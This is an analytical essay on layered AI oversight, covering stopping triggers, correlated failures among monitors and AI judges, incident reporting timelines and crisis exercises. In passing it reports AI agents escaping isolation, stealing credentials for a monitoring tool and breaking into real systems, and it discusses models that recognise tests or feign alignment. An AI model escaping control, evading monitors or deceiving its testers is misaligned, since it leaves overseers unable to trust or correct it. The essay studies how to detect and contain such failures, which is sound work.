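To prevent gaming, Mehta suggests gradual steps announced in advance and a role for developers in setting thresholds, in addition to averages and audits. Gradual steps help because ten increases costing $30 million each leave less to gain from rushing past any one of them. Giving developers a role may make them more willing to comply, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the thresholds. The simplest protection against a rush is to apply new rules to models already in use. Regulators could guard against concealment by requiring tests on fixed dates or at fixed levels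 of computing power, so that a developer can't postpone an unwelcome result.

Amodei's waiting period would need similar care. If it applied only to a "significantly more powerful" model, a developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait.

### Automatic triggers or judgment

The best argument for automatic triggers is that they take the decision away from people who would lose by stopping. They also let a company prepare, since everyone knows in advance what a result will require. And if the same trigger binds every developer, none has to fear that the others will continue. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an industry-wide version in which a developer pauses when its model fails its evaluations, other developers learn of the danger and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

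There is also a good case for relying on judgment rather than fixed triggers. Nobody can write a trigger for an unforeseen danger, and the halt of Astra in September and Anthropic's delay in November both happened because people decided that more caution was needed. A fixed trigger would also have kept Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying models in force after the company came to think it was too low.

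These arguments support an automatic rule for stopping and human judgment for resuming. Stopping has to be quick and usually does less harm than a disaster would. Resuming requires somebody to weigh evidence that the rule's authors could not foresee, preferably people who don't profit from the answer. Executives should also remain free to stop earlier than the rule requires. Lawmakers could extend the same principle to the text of a framework by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. OpenAI then could not have used its reading of its framework to excuse the model published with that reading.

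Financial penalties could strengthen such a rule. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers file their plans for specified dangers and post bonds, which they lose if a declared trigger is met and they fail to act. In the example at the start, rewriting the promise cost $40 million and keeping it cost $120 million. Losing a $100 million bond would raise the cost of rewriting to $140 million, so keeping the promise would be cheaper. But the bond would also add $100 million to the developer's incentive to report nineteen break-ins instead of twenty-three, so someone else would have to run the test.

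## Shared failures and gaps between layers

The usual response to an unreliable layer is to add more layers. If a developer has reasons to report nineteen break-ins instead of twenty-three, an outside evaluator can rerun the test, and a government agency can run it a third time. Adding layers works only if each one catches dangers that the others miss.

### The arithmetic of combined layers

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given dangerous model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

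Real layers seldom fail independently. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain for industrial safety equipment. Beta (β) is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that disables every layer at once. If β is 20%, the calculation goes as follows:

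1. Of each layer's 10% misses, 2 percentage points come from the common cause and 8 from the layer's own faults.
2. The common cause makes all three layers miss together 2% of the time.
3. All three layers miss because of their own separate faults 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 of the time, or about 0.05%.
4. Together that makes about 2.05%.

About 205 of the 10,000 dangerous models now get through, about twenty times as many as before. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only about 5 of them, while halving β to 10% would stop almost 100.

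A β of 20% would be high for factory equipment. One industry checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and an older one reaches 30% only if a system is rated worst on every factor. The model also assumes that a common cause always disables every layer, which overstates the risk when a fault affects only two of three.

More layers also mean more chances for a false alarm. If three independent layers each wrongly flag 5% of safe models and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring two layers to agree lowers this rate but increases misses. In the table, "shared faults" means that a fifth of each layer's misses and a fifth of its false alarms come from a common cause.

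| Layers needed for an alarm | Misses, independent | Misses, shared faults | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| Two of three | 3% | 4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| All three | 27% | 24% | 0.01% | 1% |

Extra layers can make a system worse. In the earlier example, with 100 dangerous models among 10,000 and each miss as bad as 50 false alarms, a single layer caused a total loss of 995. Three independent layers, any of which can raise the alarm, cause a loss of about 1,400, because the extra false alarms outweigh the extra dangerous models caught. If two of the three layers must agree, the loss falls to about 210, or about 340 if the layers share faults. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, both rules cause less than half the loss of a single layer.

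### Swiss cheese and its critics

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the mistakes and violations of people at work, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions that managers and designers may have created years earlier, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures or alarms that nobody trusts.

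A latent condition can create gaps in several layers at once. If a launch date gives the outside evaluator five days to test a model, the company's own reviewers probably have no more time than that. Reason thought organizations could do more about latent conditions than about individual mistakes, because they can find and fix latent conditions before an accident.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action, which limits its use for AI because attackers look for holes. If one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 gets through every layer, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An AI model may also pass several tests for the same reason, that it recognizes them as tests.

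In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) questioned whether adding layers is safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Redundant parts can share a fault. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that had several hydraulic lines in case one failed. They all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them together.

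People also check less carefully when they believe others are checking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman guesses that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers.

Finally, operators may use the added safety to take more risk, as drivers may go faster once they have seat belts. An AI developer could rely on a separate classifier to block dangerous requests and release a model that refuses fewer of them. The developer would then depend mostly on the classifier, even though the system nominally has two layers.

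In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76% and six stop none. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Six guards then stop about 91% of attacks. If the reduction is 5%, they stop more than 99%.

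Bunn added that having more guards can also make each one braver, since guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run. An AI evaluator might likewise be more willing to report bad news if another team is likely to confirm it.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of the three objections. Shared faults could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made this worse, but extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire. A simulation can't establish how real guards behave, let alone AI evaluators. Still, of the three objections, shared faults have the most support and are the easiest to look for in advance.

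### What AI layers have in common

Engineers look for coupling factors, which expose several parts to the same cause of failure, such as common software, staff, procedures or location. Mehta lists equivalents for AI companies, including base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites, software for running agents, and employees who move between companies. Several of these also connect a company to the people who check it.

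| What layers share | How one fault could disable several layers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Simulations without a hospital network hide the same danger from every evaluator | Each evaluator keeps some tests of its own |
| The developer's data | Every outside reviewer reads the same incomplete transcripts | Reviewers search the original logs |
| Similar AI models as monitors | All the monitors overlook the same attack | Mix different kinds of model and add human checks |
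| Computer systems | An agent that steals cloud credentials can also reach the monitoring tool | Run monitors on separate systems with separate credentials |
| Staff | Evaluators who trained together dismiss the same warning sign | Hire some testers from other fields |
| Funders | One donor withdraws and several evaluators shrink in the same year | Draw money from several sources |

The Hugging Face attack involved several of these links, since the agents read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool and the outside investigators depended on OpenAI's data and models.

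Researchers have measured shared errors best among AI models that judge other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked such judges which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information is

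n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which corresponds very roughly to a β of 60%. A majority of the three was wrong 6.7% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 2%.

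Other studies also found that models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Models that graded less accurate models scored them too high, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to see, while those mistakes also become more alike.

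Using AI judges with different designs may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge also made correlated errors, although it tested only two judges of that other kind.

None of these studies tested whether monitors overlook the same escaping agent, so β for that task could be higher or lower. But they show that buying monitors from different companies isn't enough. Mixing strong and weak models may help more. In the work by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models from different companies. Weak models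 may therefore be more useful for flagging disagreements to a person than as equal voters.

A less reliable layer can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the existing monitor misses 10% of attacks. If a second monitor also misses 10%, and 60% of those misses come from causes it shares with the first (β = 60%), about 6% of attacks go undetected. With one that misses 20% but fails independently, 2% do.

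### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked the same question about alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave safely in the first place. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

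They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
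- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Dung and Mai then judged, from the literature and their own reasoning, which conditions could defeat which techniques. They ran no experiments.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it, of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
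| AI feedback | An AI rates answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
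| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

(The text of the paper is less favorable to iterated amplification than its table. It says the technique may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise the count to 4.)

The first three techniques in the table are cheap and fit easily into today's training, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because at least one of them withstands each condition except dangerous generalization, which could defeat every technique but Scientist AI. But no one has yet shown that debate works in training a leading model, and Scientist AI would probably produce less capable systems, which companies have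 little reason to build.

The comparison can't provide a value for β, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different models, and other experts might fill in the table differently. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising because these methods differ so much from training. But a model that pretends to be safe during training would have the same reason to pretend during a test, so the training and the test could fail together.

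### Dangers between categories

Layers can also fail because they all miss the same dangers. Mengesha points out that frontier safety frameworks divide dangers into separate categories and lack triggers for dangers that span more than one. One example is a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory. Another is a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the situation is.

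Suppose the hypothetical developer's model breaks into nineteen simulated networks, one fewer than the cyber threshold, and also scores just below the threshold for biology. It sets off neither trigger, although someone could combine the two abilities to attack a laboratory. An outside evaluator that tests the same two categories separately would also pass it. Mehta's four working groups would have a similar gap if each report went to only one of them. Sending each report to every group whose field it concerns, with one group in charge, would close much of the gap for little money.

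### Companies that don't tell one another

A channel for sharing warnings between companies might have led to an earlier response to the break-ins of 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team saw its own agents getting around their isolation, but Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public statement in July. A private warning in May could have started that search about eight weeks earlier. But a company can share only what it has recognized as a warning, and OpenAI's leaders did not yet know what the team had seen.

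Mengesha attributes the lack of coordination partly to incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty also discourages cooperation. In experiments modeled on climate change, players stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they did not know where the danger point was, even though preventing it would have left them all better off.

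Separate emergency plans can also fail together. For example, three developers might each plan to call the same small firm of investigators. Each plan would look sound by itself, but if all three companies were attacked at once, two would have to wait. Mengesha's proposed registry would also include the plans of cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts among them. This could help even if the plans were not legally binding, because each organization would know what the others intended to do.

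Matching reports from two companies to Mehta's coordinator may be a coincidence. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance of filing a mistaken report about a given kind of attack in any month. Two or more will do so in about 3% of months. If the coordinator tracks twenty kinds of attack, it will see a false match every six or seven weeks on average. Two companies can also report the same false alarm because they used the same faulty test, so the staff should find out where each result came from before treating one as confirmation of the other.

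A single coordinator could be a common cause of failure. If its office is overloaded or hacked, or its staff are afraid to offend the government, every warning stops there. Developers could send urgent technical warnings to one another and to the coordinator at the same time. Limiting those messages to the attack and the defense against it would leave less room for companies to discuss release dates or prices.

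### Countries and developers outside the system

Even a good warning system misses dangerous models from developers it doesn't cover. Suppose a system covers 80% of dangerous models and catches 98% of those. It then catches about 78% of all dangerous models. Improving the layers until they catch 99.9% of the dangerous models they cover would raise that to about 80%, while extending coverage to 90% would raise it to about 88%.

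Other fields have built international systems for reporting and classifying incidents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats by fixed deadlines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha notes that such systems had decades to develop trust and common procedures. The events they cover are also easier to classify than most AI failures.

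Mehta would model the system on the Basel banking rules, with minimum standards that national regulators apply and a public dashboard of each country's progress. Countries would recognize one another's oversight, and export controls would put pressure on those that stayed out. Mehta considers unanimity unrealistic but thinks that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to discourage companies from moving to avoid the rules. That is plausible for a company that needs customers or chips from those places, but the agreement would have much less effect on a government that wants its own developers to carry on. For developers that refuse to comply, Mehta relies on other measures, such as controls on computing power.

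Common standards can also spread a mistake. If every country adopts the same test, a flaw in it misleads them all. If countries also accept one another's approvals, one careless evaluator can clear a model everywhere. International rules should therefore standardize what developers report, how quickly they report it, and how they describe severity, but leave countries free to test in different ways. Mehta's reporting form partly follows this principle, since it is modeled on a banking rule that standardizes disclosures without prescribing how banks manage risk.

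Strict rules can also reduce coverage by pushing work out of sight. Norman observes that dedicated workers get around security measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open locked doors. If an experiment on a registered system needs three days of approval, an engineer with a deadline may run it on an unregistered one. Suppose strict rules catch 95% of visible dangers but cause 10% of all dangers to be hidden, while lighter rules catch 90% of visible dangers and cause only 2% to be hidden. The strict rules then catch about 86% of all dangers, and the lighter ones about 88%.

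To reduce this problem, Mehta would apply the rules only to frontier projects and the main providers of computing power, and give smaller developers supervised spaces for experiments. Including the providers also helps because a cloud company may notice a large training run that its customer never reported. The cloud company would be less likely to miss the same things as the developer, though it could not see work on computers the developer owns.

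## Testing the system before it is needed

A year without alarms may mean that no dangerous event happened or that every layer missed one, and finding out which by waiting takes a very long time.

Suppose the hypothetical developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault has left its monitor unable to detect escaping agents. Agents try to escape in about one year in ten, and a working monitor catches 90% of attempts, so it stays silent in 91% of years. After a year without an alarm, the chance that the monitor is blind is

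0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.91) ≈ 0.22.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the absence of alarms. Suppose staff instead stage a harmless escape attempt, which a working monitor would have a 10% chance of missing. If no alarm sounds, the chance that the monitor is blind rises from 20% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), or about 71%. Without the test, it would take about 24 years with no alarms to raise the chance that high.

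A planted signal, such as a staged attempt, shows whether a layer detects a danger that the testers have thought of. A timed exercise starts with the alert and measures how long people take to act. Investigators who study real near misses can find dangers that no tester imagined, but only if somebody noticed the near miss.

### Planted signals and near misses

Each layer needs its own kind of planted test. A researcher could test an evaluation team by giving it a model trained to hide its hacking skill. An agent could test a monitor by trying to reach an outside address that the company secretly controls. Two companies could test a coordinator by sending it matching fake reports mixed in with fifty real ones.

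Catching a few planted attacks is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that misses 10% of attacks has a 35% chance of catching ten out of ten, but only a 4% chance of catching thirty out of thirty.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at frontier companies, to learn how good defenses must be to detect and block an attack. The exercises would start with volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The precedent is an earlier government exercise in which even unsophisticated attacks got through, which helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

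Planted tests also affect the people who answer alerts. If a developer gets 200 severe alerts a year, of which 4 are real, and adds 20 planted ones, the share that deserves a full response rises from 2% to 11%. That may keep staff alert, but 20 of the 24 alerts that deserve a full response are drills, and a tired engineer may assume that the next one is too. Staff therefore have to treat every alert as real until the organizer ends the drill, and the organizer has to remove the planted alerts from the incident records afterwards.

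Near misses test a warning system without a staged exercise, but companies have to recognize them. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an outside attacker manipulated the agent, its actions count as instructed. A developer often can't tell at first whether there was an attacker, so it should preserve the evidence before classifying the event.

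The UK AI Security Institute has shown that an evaluator can disclose its own failures quickly. On August 6, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute had described its agents' misbehavior in tests it had run the week before.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

The 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, is a simple public health standard for timing the whole chain from detection to response. It gives health workers seven days to detect an outbreak after it starts and one more day to notify the responsible authority. Responders then have another seven days to complete seven early actions, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public.

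*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Stage | Target | Events that met it | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 22 (54%) | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notification | 1 day | 29 (71%) | 0 days | 24 days |
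| First response completed | 7 days | 20 (49%) | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | | 11 (27%) | | |

Almost three quarters of the events missed at least one target, even though the medians look respectable. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fever met all three targets, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did.

The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. When notification failed, it was most often because whoever had found the outbreak did not tell the right authority. The main obstacle to response was a lack of money and other resources. Responders took a first step within a day in 80% of events, so the difficulty was in completing the response. Nigeria set up a fund to pay quickly for outbreak investigations, and its median response time fell from six days to two.

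Officials chose the events and assessed their own performance, so the results may overstate how well they did. Such a study also can't include outbreaks that nobody detected, because they have no detection date. Bochner and colleagues had not yet tested whether meeting the target reduces illness and death.

Thailand has since applied the target to far more events. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, assessed 1,435 of them. Officials met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but all three in only 50%. Three fairly good stages in a row produce a mediocre system. (If the stages succeeded independently, the combined figure would be about 52%.)

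In an earlier Thai pilot, a review found that officials had been slow to detect an outbreak of diarrhea in a camp because aid workers there were using the wrong channels to contact local health staff. The authorities quickly set up a protocol for sharing data. OpenAI made a very similar mistake when it emailed Australia's public tip inbox.

### The intervals an AI version would need

In two of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the companies missed the first two targets badly. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal and at least 29 more to tell the Australian agency. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in Philadelphia and nine days to tell the police.

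The response to the Hugging Face attack looks better if the clock starts when the break-in began. OpenAI stopped the evaluation eight days later and told the victim a day after that. If the clock starts with the agents' first forbidden messages on May 12, detection took about 14 days and the victim heard 55 days after that. Because the score depends largely on the starting point, an AI standard could start the clock at the first action outside an agent's permitted limits, which logs can usually date to the second.

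Seven days is also far too long for an attack in progress. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. But a developer can shut down its own agents with a command, while a health ministry has no such control over a virus. Containment therefore needs its own deadline, before the one for notification. A dangerous test result is less urgent, as long as the developer holds back the model.

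The figures below are only illustrative.

| Interval | An agent is attacking a real system | A model fails a danger test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes from the first forbidden action | 3 days from the end of the test |
| Containment | 1 hour from the alert | The same day, by blocking release and limiting internal use |
| Notification | 1 day, to the victim and the coordinator | 3 days, to the coordinator |
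| Wider response | 7 days for other developers to search their own logs | 30 days for defenders to begin repairs |

The one-hour limit is close to OpenAI's new rule for pausing work after an alert. The last row matters because other developers may have the same problem without knowing it.

### When scores on paper mislead

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their preparedness for epidemics and ranked the United States first. COVID-19 began spreading within months, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test the scores.

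An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index and a second set of scores based on expert visits with deaths per million people up to July 2020. Both correlations were weak and in the wrong direction (r = 0.31 and 0.37), so countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths.

Later work suggests the opposite. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores went with higher death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom early in the pandemic (r = 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (r = −0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the early result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started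 sooner.

Differences in how completely countries record deaths explain much of the puzzle. A country that has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90% of them reports 90, while a country that has 200 and records 30% reports only 60 and looks safer. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear relation in the official figures between the index and deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After corrections for missing data and age, each 10% increase in the index score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, although the uncertainty range extended to no effect.

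So the scores were somewhat informative, but they were a weak guide to what a country would do under pressure. The grades that researchers give companies' safety frameworks call for the same caution, because they assess documents. Ranking AI developers by reported incidents would be even worse, because a developer that had ten incidents and found and reported nine would look three times as dangerous as one that had twenty and reported three.

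### Crimson Contagion

The United States had also rehearsed for a pandemic. From August 13 to 16, 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated the global spread of a new flu virus. It involved the White House National Security Council, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes much of what went wrong a few months later. In the exercise, HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion in new funding immediately. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and foreign suppliers could not fill the gap. HHS and the federal disaster agency used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House,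 so officials were unsure which briefing was authoritative. States did not know how to request supplies, and they closed schools at different times.

The assistant secretary responsible for the exercise signed the covering message on December 9, which was 115 days after the exercise ended. The message included a request for participants to write solutions into their policies and plans, but no deadline. HHS issued the report in January 2020, with instructions to share it only with people who needed to know.

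HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported in March 2020 that the administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. The Times account, reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, explains that the planning took place many layers down in the bureaucracy and apparently never got enough attention from Congress or the top of the executive branch.

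Nobody could have built mask factories in five months, but officials could have taken a week to settle who sends briefings to the White House. Some participants used what they had learned. In *How New Mexico prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast from the American research organization CNA, two people who worked on the state's response discuss how the exercise shaped it. Lessons seem to have lasted best where the people who learned them could also apply them.

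### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to rehearse AI crises, mostly through table-top discussions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its leverage.

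The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not test the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

American games have had similar results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about losing control of AI, in which players wanted rapid technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games in which China exploited American anger about AI. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond,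 and state officials might have had to act without clear contact with Washington. Teams in a NATO exercise on AI-enabled attacks also coordinated too poorly for a real crisis, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

These games are useful for showing where officials get confused, but they can't show whether a real alarm would sound or how long a real shutdown would take. Players in several games asked for better early warning, but that is weak evidence that a particular system would work. Exercises that use real procedures come closer to a real test. In CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, for example, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft of CISA's playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

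Companies have published much less. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams work through crisis scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. It also reports that the companies' planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. That may help shape the laws that follow a disaster, but it won't help anyone stop an agent sooner.

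### Mehta's exercise program

Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and suggests three scenarios: an insider tries to steal from a developer through its internal agent, an attacker corrupts the training pipeline through a supplier, and capabilities surge at several companies at once. The last would test whether a coordinator can see patterns that no single company sees, which Mehta admits is still unproven.

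Mehta names four measures but leaves their exact definitions open. The table suggests workable ones.

| Measure | Possible definition | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to triage | Hours until the coordinator has ranked a report and sent it to the right group | Staff can rank quickly and wrongly |
| Uptake of mitigations | Share of warned companies that have applied the fix after a week | A company may fix one system and forget another |
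| Duration of compromise | Time from the attacker's entry to complete removal | A second way in may go unnoticed |
| Quality of disclosure | Share of outside defenders who can recognize the attack from the report | Results depend on the defenders' skill |

The results would be used to revise the response plans and the restrictions on developers. Mehta also wants to compare teams that use the new scheme with teams that respond as they do now. Both groups would need equal training, since a team that has just practiced anything will probably do better.

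Even then, small improvements would be hard to detect. If triage times typically varied by 10 hours and the scheme cut them by 5, the organizers would need about 63 exercises in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only a handful of frontier developers, the program is much better suited to finding large failures, such as a report that never reaches anyone.

### From findings to fixes

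An exercise or investigation is complete only when somebody has fixed the problems it found. The people who handled the response shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. Outside investigators also need records that the company has not selected for them, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. Developers should therefore preserve logs automatically from the moment of an alert. MeriTalk reports that CISA now urges organizations to make sure they can collect and preserve evidence quickly.

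Each finding also needs an owner and a public deadline. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. It publishes its recommendations, and the transportation secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days. A written answer doesn't guarantee that the problem gets fixed, so someone also has to check the result, as GovAI's brief on incident reporting recommends.

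The best check is to repeat the test that failed. Staging an escape attempt before OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July might have revealed the hole that let agents back onto the internet. Federal practices issued in October call for confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but they are voluntary.

Companies and agencies can also stage exercises to look good. A company can announce the date, choose a scenario it has practiced, put its best engineers on duty and then publish the good result. Even honest programs weaken over time, and Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady investment turns into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

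Publishing pass rates would make this worse, because it would reward easy drills. It would be better for outsiders to choose the scenario and the hour, list the problems they find, and publish how many the company fixed by the deadline. Some drills should start early on a Sunday with whoever is on call, since all three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend.
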